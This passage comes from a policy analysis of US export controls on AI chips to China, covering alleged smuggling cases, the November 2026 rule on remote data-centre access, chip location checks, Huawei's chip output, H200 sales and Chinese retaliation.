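The three explanations have different consequences for a cut-off. If better methods produced K3, a restricted developer can largely make up for lost compute itself, and stricter enforcement will not change that much. If K3 was trained on restricted chips, those chips got past the controls, and better enforcement might still work. Distillation lets a developer follow closely with less compute, but only while there is a more advanced model it can query. If K3 relied on distillation, an authority worried about followers would have to guard access to the leading models as well as the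 chips. There is some evidence for all three explanations, but nothing published so far shows how much each contributed.

K3's weakness, its running cost, is less disputed. Ball found it "very token hungry", meaning that it writes a lot of text before reaching an answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis put its average cost at $0.94 per task, not far below the $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that needs so much inference is expensive for a company short of chips to offer. Like Chan, Ball sees the chip shortage as one reason Chinese developers publish their weights, but he thinks Beijing's relaxed attitude to the risks matters more.

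### China without the controls

All these measurements compare China with the United States. Measuring the effect of the controls would require comparing China with how it would have done if it had been free to buy chips since 2022, which nobody can observe. A six-month lag might have been just as long without the controls, or might not have existed. Qian notes that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and that Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth of American salaries. Either could hold a company back even if it had all the chips it wanted.

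The controls have also changed. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, expect H200 sales to help Chinese companies make up for their shortage of training compute in the short term. If the lag shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, as AISI found for hacking, looser rules and better Chinese methods could both be reasons.

Researchers have a few ways to estimate what would have happened without the controls. Miller does this for chipmaking, starting from a specific event. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, would have received its first extreme ultraviolet machine from ASML in 2019 if the United States had not persuaded the Dutch government to block the sale. He thinks SMIC would then have bought many more, and would probably have become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips after TSMC. The first delivery is close to certain, but the later steps depend on what the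 Chinese government and SMIC's competitors would have done. There is no comparable event for AI models. The delay formula is another way to make an estimate, but the number of months it gives depends on a guess about how much more compute China would have had.

The rental rule of November 2026 may provide a better test because it affects some Chinese developers much more than others. Paul Triolo, of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on foreign data centres with advanced Nvidia chips, while other developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. DeepSeek and Z.ai have been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips. If Moonshot and Alibaba fall behind DeepSeek during 2027 after keeping pace with it before, the loss of compute would be the natural explanation. Chan already expects the gap between Chinese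 and American models to widen in the near term. The comparison will be imperfect, however, because the safeguards against distillation tightened in the same months and also affect some of these companies more than others.

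## Smuggled chips and rented data centres

Some of the compute behind recent Chinese models probably comes from chips that the United States has tried to keep from Chinese companies. Smugglers send chips to China through other countries. Chinese companies also rent chips in foreign data centres, which American rules largely allowed until November 2026. The known figures suggest that renting supplies more compute than smuggling, though both estimates are rough.

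### Smuggling through third countries

A smuggler typically uses a company outside China that poses as the final buyer. The company orders servers, often from an American manufacturer, and sends them on to China under false papers. The US House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates competition with China, lists the main cases since early 2025 in a table. The only guilty plea in the table is from the Gatekeeper case, and everything else is an allegation.

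| Date | Defendants | Alleged scale | Alleged method |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Three people charged in Singapore | Not given | A shell company posed as the user of Dell and Super Micro servers |
| August 2025 | Two people charged in Los Angeles | Tens of millions of dollars | At least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia |
| November 2025 | Four people charged over a front company in Tampa | $3.89 million in payments from China | Exports through Malaysia and Thailand |
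| December 2025 | Three people in "Operation Gatekeeper" | At least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, including attempted exports | Warehouse workers relabelled chips with an invented brand and declared them as adapters |
| March 2026 | A co-founder of Super Micro and two associates | $2.5 billion of servers | Dummy servers and forged documents deceived auditors |
| March 2026 | Three people charged over an attempted order | 750 servers worth $170 million | Front companies in Thailand |

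The committee does not convert these sums into chips, but we can guess from the prices. The 750 servers would have cost about $227,000 each, or $28,000 per chip if each server held eight. At that price, $2.5 billion buys about 88,000 chips. Newer chips cost more. A project in Malaysia worth a little over $2.5 billion, described below, provided about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200s and the equipment around them. If the allegation is correct, the Super Micro case alone probably involved between 36,000 and 88,000 chips.

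This figure leaves out any smuggling that prosecutors haven't found, but it is still large for China. According to the committee, US officials thought Huawei could make at most about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. But the committee also cites reports that more than 400,000 H200s could reach ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent under American licences, over four times the upper guess for the largest smuggling case. Smugglers can also offer chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, such as the B200, which the licences don't cover.

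### Claims that Chinese models used banned chips

The most detailed claim concerns DeepSeek. The committee cites a December 2025 news report that the company was developing its next major model on "several thousand" Blackwell chips. In February 2026 an unnamed senior US official confirmed to Reuters that DeepSeek was using such chips, probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of the chips, so examining the finished model may not show whether DeepSeek used them.

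Several thousand chips would be enough to matter. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H200 by the US government's measure. A developer with 5,000 B200s could complete the 10²⁶-operation training run from the earlier example in a little over eight months, compared with three months on 30,000 H200s.

In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Singh does not specify whether the chips were smuggled or rented. That matters because a model trained on Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia is evidence that somebody broke the rules, while training in Malaysia points to a gap in them. The White House's accusations against Moonshot in July covered both chips it had bought and chips it had used abroad.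 BIS confirmed that month that it was formally investigating Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips, The Information reported. Officials had also begun preliminary discussions about putting Moonshot on the Entity List.

### Renting chips abroad

Since late 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it operates. But the rule did not expressly cover a foreign data centre that bought the chips and rented them to a Chinese customer. BIS had advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

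The bureau tightened its position in May 2025. According to Mondaq, it warned that supplying chips to a data centre that trains models for Chinese companies could be a sign of prohibited military or intelligence use. The warning did not stop the business. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of American AI chips.

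The House committee cites news reports that Alibaba was training its latest Qwen models in South-East Asian data centres, and that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was using a company called Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia. Aolani had owned only about $100 million of hardware before the ByteDance deal, which increased that roughly 25-fold. Those chips are about as fast as 82,000 H200s and could complete the 10²⁶-operation run in around five weeks. The deal is worth as much as the goods in the largest smuggling prosecution.

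The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has made the only current national estimate. It forecasts that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh, who cites Nikkei Asia. Singh gives neither a method nor a range, so these numbers are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates. They also depend on how many chips inside China one counts, which is uncertain because reports have suggested that many sit idle.

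Taken at face value, the forecast implies that ending all rental would have a fairly small effect nationally. With g at 4.5, the formula gives a delay of a little over two months for a country that loses a quarter of its compute and about three months for one that loses a third. But the loss would fall hardest on companies such as Moonshot that prefer to train on machines rented abroad.

### The rule of November 2026

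BIS released its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on publication three days later. The bureau did not write the rule; its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). WilmerHale takes the unusual wording as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

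One part of the rule, aimed at smuggling, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer wants them for. Buyers with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports on what it shipped and to whom. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* points out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google can therefore keep filling their data centres in Singapore while local competitors wait for licences.

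Another part of the rule targets renting and applies in every foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, requires a licence when a supplier knows that chips are going to a data centre that gives "a significant volume of computing power" to companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. China is on that list, along with Russia, Iran and 19 others. WilmerHale notes that this part does not exempt American operators abroad.

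The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip can perform each second by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. National Law Review calculates that 758 H200s or 334 B200s would exceed the threshold. BIS adds up the TPP of the chips that all the covered companies receive at one data centre, or across several that share work over a network.

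This threshold is strict for training, since a 10²⁶-operation run would take more than ten years on 758 H200s. It is much looser for inference, because the same chips could hold 47 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3. ByteDance's reported arrangement in Malaysia is about 108 times the threshold.

The rule gives data centres several duties:

- They must be able to show their chip supplier how they check customers, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If a data centre refuses or can't answer, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt.
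- They need a licence before they start renting above the threshold to Chinese companies, even if the chips are already installed and somebody else imported them.
- They must look beyond the immediate customer. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a non-Chinese customer that uses the chips to train or supply models for someone in China.
- If they were already providing such services before the rule, they have 90 days to obtain a licence, until 17 February 2027, or they face restrictions on future chip supplies.

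BIS will decide these applications case by case. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, provided the supplier reports the arrangement. Systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify.

The main penalty for a foreign operator is losing access to future chips. That is a serious threat to a company that wants to expand, but less so to one that already has all the machines it needs. BIS also says it may act against countries that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting their exports to the United States.

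### Gaps and legal doubts

The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips in them were never exported. A Chinese company can still lease capacity there, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. The Remote Access Security Act might close this gap by extending export-control law to cloud services. Tang and Tran read it as a way to clarify whether BIS can restrict foreign customers' use of chips in the United States. The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in mid-January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but it had not become law when WilmerHale reviewed its progress on 18 November.

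BIS had lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed new authority to regulate rental, but it then issued the rule without that authority. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether existing law supports every part of the rule, so a data centre that loses its Chinese customers could argue in court that parts of it exceed BIS's authority.

BIS also claims that some past rentals were already illegal. It reads the 2023 rule as requiring a licence to supply chips to a data centre if a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power. It invites companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls these claims "contestable". If they are correct, a data centre built mainly for one Chinese customer may have been in breach of the rules for years without anyone in Washington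 objecting.

### Megaspeed and the first reactions

The first prominent target was Megaspeed, a Singapore company that has bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across South-East Asia. Authorities in the United States and Singapore are investigating whether it diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies breaking export rules. According to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, the US government put the company and six related entities in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on the Entity List on 24 November. For the three entities listed under Malaysia, it cited a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion, a much lower standard than a criminal court would require.

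Malaysia's trade ministry quickly had the country's investment agency tell data centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven. The government had already said that the country's data centres must comply with the new American rule (CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026)). Singapore was more guarded, saying it was studying the rule, talking to affected companies and looking for ways to keep "trusted access" for its own firms. Its home affairs ministry has complained that American investigators gave it little help with its smuggling inquiries, despite repeated requests.

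Greg Poling of CSIS told Okun and Viterale, in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*, that companies in the region that want the best American chips "can't have Chinese customers, period". The rules are less strict than that, since they allow rental below the threshold, and rental above it can be licensed. But an operator may well choose to drop its Chinese customers rather than prove who owns each of them.

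By early December the visible effects were mostly on investment. A property consultant in Johor, Malaysia's main data centre hub, told The Straits Times that investors were staying but choosing projects more carefully. Malaysia has a lot at stake, since data centres and cloud computing made up 35 per cent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. Analysts expected slower spending there and in Thailand until companies knew how easily BIS would grant licences. The effect on compute will take longer to appear, because existing services can continue until mid-February.

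Tang and Tran warned in February that tighter cloud rules could push Chinese companies to buy hardware, including smuggled chips, or to use providers in countries that define remote access more narrowly. Moonshot's search for machines in Europe is an early sign of this shift, although the rule applies there as well.

### What a location check can show

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have security features that can reliably detect diversion. The usual proposal is a location check, in which a chip exchanges messages with servers at known places and the delay shows the maximum distance between them. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that completes a round trip with a server in Singapore within ten milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres of it. The owner can delay the answer to make the chip look further away,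 but can't make the signal travel faster. The method works only if each chip can prove its identity with a key that nobody can copy to another machine.

Tang and Tran report that early versions of location checks are accurate to a few hundred miles. That is enough to tell Malaysia from Inner Mongolia, but a chip's country could be uncertain near a border. Northern Thailand, for example, is less than 200 miles from China. Nvidia's software appears to work only on Blackwell chips. Participants in Tang and Tran's discussions saw location checks mainly as a way to decide where to look. If a chip stopped responding or turned up in an unexpected country, for instance, an inspector would still have to find out why.

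Such a check would have made the alleged Super Micro scheme harder. An auditor inspecting a warehouse can mistake a dummy server for a real one, but a dummy can't send the replies expected from the missing chips if those chips' keys are secure. The check would not have stopped ByteDance's arrangement, because the chips in Malaysia were where their owner said they were. It also can't show who is using a chip or for what purpose.

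The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposes the bill. The association, which represents chip companies, calls the required features untested and possibly infeasible, and fears they would make foreign buyers trust American chips less. Its members would bear the cost and might lose sales, but their technical objection could still be right. The bill was evidently still pending at the end of November, when Amodei was urging Congress to pass it. Earlier that month, Okun and Viterale had counted four chip security bills awaiting a vote.

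### Recognising one customer

Cutting off one developer's cloud access raises the same problem as the November rule, but makes it harder to solve. The rule sorts customers by where they and their owners are based, which company registers at least partly reveal. A developer trying to escape a cut-off could rent through a reseller, a business partner or a new company with unrelated owners. BIS expects Chinese companies to try such tactics, and mentions restructurings and spin-offs as ways to avoid the rule. But a provider can check only what the customer and public records disclose, and the developer needs to fool only one provider that has enough chips.

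It could also divide its work among several providers so that no single rental looks suspicious. The rule counts linked data centres together, but an operator may not know that a customer has linked its machines to another operator's. Some of Tang and Tran's participants thought that if a developer can split a job across ten clusters, the monitoring threshold has to be about ten times lower. To spot the pattern, someone would have to compare payments, identities and job times across many accounts, most of them belonging to universities, start-ups and other lawful users.

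No cloud company can do that alone, because it does not know who its competitors' customers are. An effective cut-off would need a shared record of large customers, or an authority that receives reports from every provider, including those in other countries. The Megaspeed listing is a modest version of this. The US government published seven names, and Malaysia passed them on to the operators of its 117 data centres. Each operator must still work out whether a customer with an unfamiliar name is acting for one of the seven.

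The November rule would be little help in cutting off an American developer, because it does not cover data centres in the United States, where such a developer is most likely to rent. An order to cut off the developer would need a different legal basis.

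## Chinese self-reliance and retaliation

Critics of the controls expect Chinese companies to replace foreign chips with domestic ones over time, and some also blame the controls for provoking Beijing into restricting its own exports. The evidence only partly supports these critics. Chinese chips are taking a growing share of the Chinese market, but Huawei, the largest Chinese producer, will make less than 4 per cent as much computing power in 2026 as Nvidia. Beijing banned exports of several minerals to the United States in response to a chip rule, then suspended the ban after 11 months.

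### Chinese chip output

Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million. It measures each company's output by multiplying the number of chips by their speed relative to Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. By this measure, Huawei's 2026 output would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's would equal 23 million. At the top of Epoch AI's range, Huawei's output would be 6 per cent of Nvidia's.

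China has other AI chip suppliers besides Huawei. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* counts at least nine Chinese companies with more than 10,000 AI chips shipped or ordered, and Alibaba has reportedly delivered over 100,000. But even if the other suppliers together matched Huawei's output, total Chinese output would still be less than 8 per cent of Nvidia's.

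Huawei may fall further behind Nvidia. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025) deliberately uses generous assumptions, under which Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. It still projects that Huawei's output will fall from 4 per cent of Nvidia's to 2 per cent, because Nvidia's chips are improving much faster. McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, wants to keep the controls, but Epoch AI's later estimate for 2026 is close to his.

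Memory is the main bottleneck. The best AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. China makes little of it, so Epoch AI thinks Huawei is getting its memory from several places in 2026:

| Huawei chip | Estimated number in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from the Chinese company CXMT |
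| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16 per cent of these chips use Chinese HBM. Chinese companies bought more than ten million stacks abroad before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

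By comparison, Huawei has plenty of factory capacity for the processors. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced silicon wafers a month in 2026, and that Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000. But many of the processors on each wafer don't work. According to the American organisation Asia Society, the share of working chips from SMIC's most advanced process is reportedly about a third of TSMC's, and the process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's equivalent.

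Larger chips have lower yields because each is more likely to contain a defect. If defects land at random, a piece of silicon with area A has none with probability e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per unit of area. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre (an invented figure), 26 per cent of 665-square-millimetre pieces would work, compared with 45 per cent of 400-square-millimetre pieces. Huawei reduced the size of its pieces by almost exactly this much between the 910C and the 950, which gives it more working chips from each wafer but leaves less room for circuits on each piece.

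Huawei's disadvantage is smaller for some kinds of inference, where memory speed matters more than processor speed. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips move the same amount of data per dollar.

A comparison with Nvidia is also a poor guide to whether China could train a dangerous model on its own chips. On paper, Huawei's 2026 output would be enough for 29 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations, each using the equivalent of 30,000 H100s. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s a year, enough for at least 400 such runs. In practice, half of the 2026 chips are designed for inference, and Huawei's software makes training difficult. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's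 chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Still, a government trying to stop a particular Chinese model could not rely on a shortage of Chinese chips for much longer.

### Who buys Chinese chips

TrendForce, a market research firm that CSIS cites, projects that Chinese companies will supply 50 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2026. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect a much higher share. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei alone expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion. It also reports Jensen Huang's statement that Nvidia's share had fallen to zero.

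Chinese suppliers can win half the market because Nvidia has left it, even if buyers get far fewer chips than they want. These market shares also leave out the machines that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The captive market seems to be improving Huawei's software, as the critics predicted. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips before releasing it in April 2026, and gave Huawei early access that it did not give Nvidia or AMD. Large customers report faults and Huawei fixes them, so later customers have fewer problems. Epoch AI thinks this process has only just begun, and notes that Chinese developers still use Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

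The critics' fear that Chinese chips would spread abroad has not come true yet. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, says the company has no plans for large-scale exports because it cannot meet demand at home, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*.

### How much the controls caused

China was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022. CSIS dates China's most ambitious programme to 2014 and 2015, and estimates public funding since then at $150 billion. The government wanted Chinese companies to supply 70 per cent of the chips used in China by the end of 2025, but they reached about 30 per cent. Chinese buyers preferred foreign chips because they were better, and this held Chinese suppliers back more than a lack of money did.

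The controls gave Chinese buyers more reason to choose domestic suppliers, since they might lose access to foreign ones. The clearest figures are for chipmaking equipment. Chinese toolmakers had 10 to 15 per cent of their home market before the controls tightened, 25 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025, above the official target of 30 per cent. CSIS believes the controls caused much of this shift, but concedes there is no comprehensive data on it.

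Comparing the years before and after the controls can't isolate their effect, because other things changed too, such as more subsidies, government orders to buy Chinese and a worldwide boom in AI. Older chips make a useful comparison because China could mostly still buy them. Its capacity to make them grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025, and it now has about half of the world's capacity. China can evidently expand very fast without a ban to motivate it. The comparison is imperfect, though, because some buyers of older chips also switched to Chinese suppliers for fear of future controls.

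Investors expect Chinese chipmakers to benefit when the US restricts China's access to chips. The day after Washington published its November 2026 rule on renting chips, SMIC's shares rose by as much as 9 per cent, while those of the AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by more than 6 per cent, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

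But the United States restricted equipment and memory as well as finished chips. A ban on Nvidia's chips sends customers to Huawei, while the bans on lithography machines and HBM limit what Huawei can deliver. SMIC fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC because it cannot buy the best machines. Chinese scientists have reportedly built their own extreme ultraviolet machine, partly from old ASML components, but Epoch AI doubts that Chinese machines will make a difference before 2030. Asia Society's article therefore describes Chinese companies' reliance on worse hardware as a success for the controls. The evidence fits a combination of the two accounts, in which the controls increased demand for Chinese chips but held back their quality and supply. A cut-off that withheld only finished chips would increase demand for Chinese chips without limiting their quality or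 supply.

Formal studies do not settle whether American restrictions spurred substitution in China. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Han, Jiang and Mei on technology policy, innovation and company performance as evidence that they did. That work appeared in 2024, so it can cover little of the period since the October 2022 rule.

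On the American side, the CSIS study of 30 chip companies found no harm to innovation, which counts against the prediction that lost Chinese sales would leave suppliers short of research money. But demand elsewhere was growing very fast at the time, and a supplier that lost a big customer in a normal market might have to cut its research. Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled to $115.8 billion in the year to October 2026, and licensed sales to China made up about 2 per cent of it, CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports. Makers of chipmaking equipment told CSIS in 2025 that their sales to China were still growing, but much more slowly than if Chinese customers had not been replacing American tools.

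### The H20 and H200

Huang argued that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American technology. Washington has tried this twice, and both times Beijing limited what Chinese companies could buy.

After Washington allowed H20 sales again in the summer of 2025, the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia ended production in late August, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia resumes production of AI chips for sale in China* (2026). McGuire called China's refusal "almost certainly" a negotiating tactic, since Chinese developers badly needed compute. SemiAnalysis also suspected that China was refusing the H20 to get a stronger chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*.

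If so, the tactic partly worked, since President Trump approved the H200 in December. But Beijing still restricted purchases. In January 2026 it let ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent buy a little over 400,000 H200s in total (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs*, 2026). It barred government agencies, the military, state-owned companies and critical infrastructure from using the chip (Kanchwala, *Nvidia Fires Up H200 AI Chip Production for China*, 2026). Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million, at about $27,000 each, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Nvidia paused production because of slow American security reviews and Chinese hesitation, then prepared to restart in March.

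On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping H200s to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips there in the quarter to 25 October, which would be about 89,000 chips if they were all H200s. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each in recent months.

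Nvidia gave no reason for stopping. Huang had just resigned, and the company may have wanted to reassure Washington. He returned as chief executive on 23 November with President Trump's help, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), so Nvidia may change course again.

The chips in Hong Kong have about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei's entire 2026 production. Beijing is leaving them there while Chinese developers complain of shortages. The government probably values a protected market for Huawei very highly or is still holding out for something better. Trump gave it some reason to hope in November, when he suggested that the United States might allow sales of Blackwell chips in two or three years.

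Chinese companies and their government evidently want different things. The critics predicted that buyers would stay with domestic chips after Washington relaxed a restriction, but orders for two million H200s look like a rush back to Nvidia, which the Chinese government prevented. Huang was right that Chinese developers prefer Nvidia's chips, but this preference does not make China dependent on them if Beijing can ration them. Beijing can import enough to relieve the worst shortages and leave the rest of the market to Huawei. American sales then add to China's compute without displacing many Chinese chips.

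Defenders of Huang's position can reply that Beijing became so cautious only because Washington had cut it off before. Nobody can test what China would have done if the United States had never restricted sales. Either way, a supplier that cuts off a customer and later offers to resume deliveries as a reward may find that the customer's government no longer wants them.

### Open-weight models

Jin and colleagues argue that the controls also encouraged China's turn to open-weight models. A company that may lose access to foreign chips and services has reason to prefer software that it can copy, change and run anywhere. Chinese developers released many more open models after 2022. Jin and colleagues try to link this increase to American policy by looking at what programmers did around four decisions: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and the export rules of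 October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

The paper's main measure is the number of forks on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A fork is a copy of a project that a programmer makes to use or change it. The paper compares the weeks around each decision with the week just before it. Weekly forks of projects related to language models rose by an average of 0.143 per project in the Chinese group, or about one extra fork every seven weeks, and by 0.012 in the American group.

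The method has serious weaknesses. GitHub's records don't reliably show where a programmer is, so Jin and colleagues inferred it from the time of day. They assigned every fork made from 00:00 to 17:59 to China and the rest to the United States. GitHub records times in UTC. If the paper used them unchanged, its Chinese group includes forks made during nearly all of Europe's working day and the morning on the American east coast.

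Other events close to some of the rules could also have affected the results. The week before the October 2022 rule was China's National Day holiday, so Chinese activity would have risen afterwards anyway. DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024, within five weeks of the December 2024 rule, and a popular new model prompts copying even without new export controls. Jin and colleagues also compare language-model projects with other software, which should remove much of the holiday effect but not the effect of a new model.

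They also report that Chinese researchers shifted towards methods that save compute. Their evidence is the difference between the numbers of Chinese and American papers on each topic. China's output of AI papers was growing quickly overall, so this difference could grow even if the share of Chinese papers that were about efficiency stayed the same.

The main limitation is that forks show use of open software, not why Moonshot or DeepSeek published its weights. Jin and colleagues call their results an association, and they note that Beijing was already promoting open source before the chip controls, in its five-year plan for 2021 to 2025. It is plausible that the controls led developers to publish models, and Kyle Chan's point about borrowing other people's compute supports this, but the study does little to establish how many models they published for that reason.

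### Retaliation

Beijing has also used its position in supply chains. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, which goes into some specialised chips, and is the leading producer of germanium, used in optical fibre and infrared equipment. It dominates the supply of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics.

| Date | Chinese measure | What it answered | Position at the end of November 2026 |
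|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Restrictions on exports of gallium and germanium | American and allied chip controls | Exporters still need licences |
| 3 December 2024 | Ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | The US chip rule of the day before | China has suspended the ban until 27 January 2027 |
| April 2025 | Controls on seven rare earths | President Trump's worldwide tariffs | Shipments remain far below earlier levels |
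| 9 October 2025 | Wider rare-earth controls, including some goods made abroad | A US rule of 29 September on affiliates of listed companies | China has suspended them until 10 January 2027 |
| 16 October 2026 | Draft export controls on AI technology | No single American measure | Consultation closed on 15 November |

Of these measures, the minerals ban is the clearest retaliation for chip rules. It came one day after the American rule, according to Caras y Caretas' *China prorroga hasta el 27 de enero la pausa al veto* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025) reports that the 2023 restrictions had already sharply raised the price of gallium. The ban then caused shortages in the United States, and some companies had to buy through third countries, according to Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025). Chinese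 smugglers get Nvidia chips in much the same way. China's suspension of the ban does not cover sales to the American military.

China had used rare earths mainly in the tariff dispute, but in October 2025 that dispute merged with the one over export controls. Washington had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies, and China announced new controls on rare earths, which a spokesman presented partly as a response, according to Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025). The Chinese controls covered foreign goods containing as little as 0.1 per cent by value of certain Chinese rare earths. Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce in South Korea. China suspended its October controls for a year. In return, the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries, according to Euro2day, and halved one of its tariffs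 to 10 per cent. The two sides did not resolve the question of China's access to Nvidia's chips, according to Macao News' *Xi-Trump summit yields results in South Korea*. Retaliation therefore won China some relief from export controls, but the central chip restrictions stayed in place.

China has also acted against individual American companies. In May 2023 its internet regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's memory chips. Micron warned that it might lose a low double-digit percentage of its revenue. In December 2024, a week after the American chip rule, China's competition authority opened an investigation into Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox, and in September 2025 the authority announced a preliminary finding against Nvidia. After the truce, the White House said that China would end its investigations of American chip companies. Beijing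 cited security in Micron's case and competition law in Nvidia's, so the link between these actions and chip controls is inferred from their timing.

Companies from other countries can also face conflicting demands from the two governments. In May 2025 Washington warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere might break American rules. China's commerce ministry responded that anyone who helped enforce the warning might be breaking Chinese law, according to SHINE's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'*. A foreign cloud provider that obeyed an American order to cut off a Chinese developer could face a similar threat.

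### China's draft controls on AI

The October 2026 proposal is harder to classify. It would add 40 technologies to China's list of controlled exports, 23 of them related to AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 14 outright bans and 26 licence requirements. Companies had to start registering exports of these technologies immediately, before the rules were final. China had not required this with any earlier draft.

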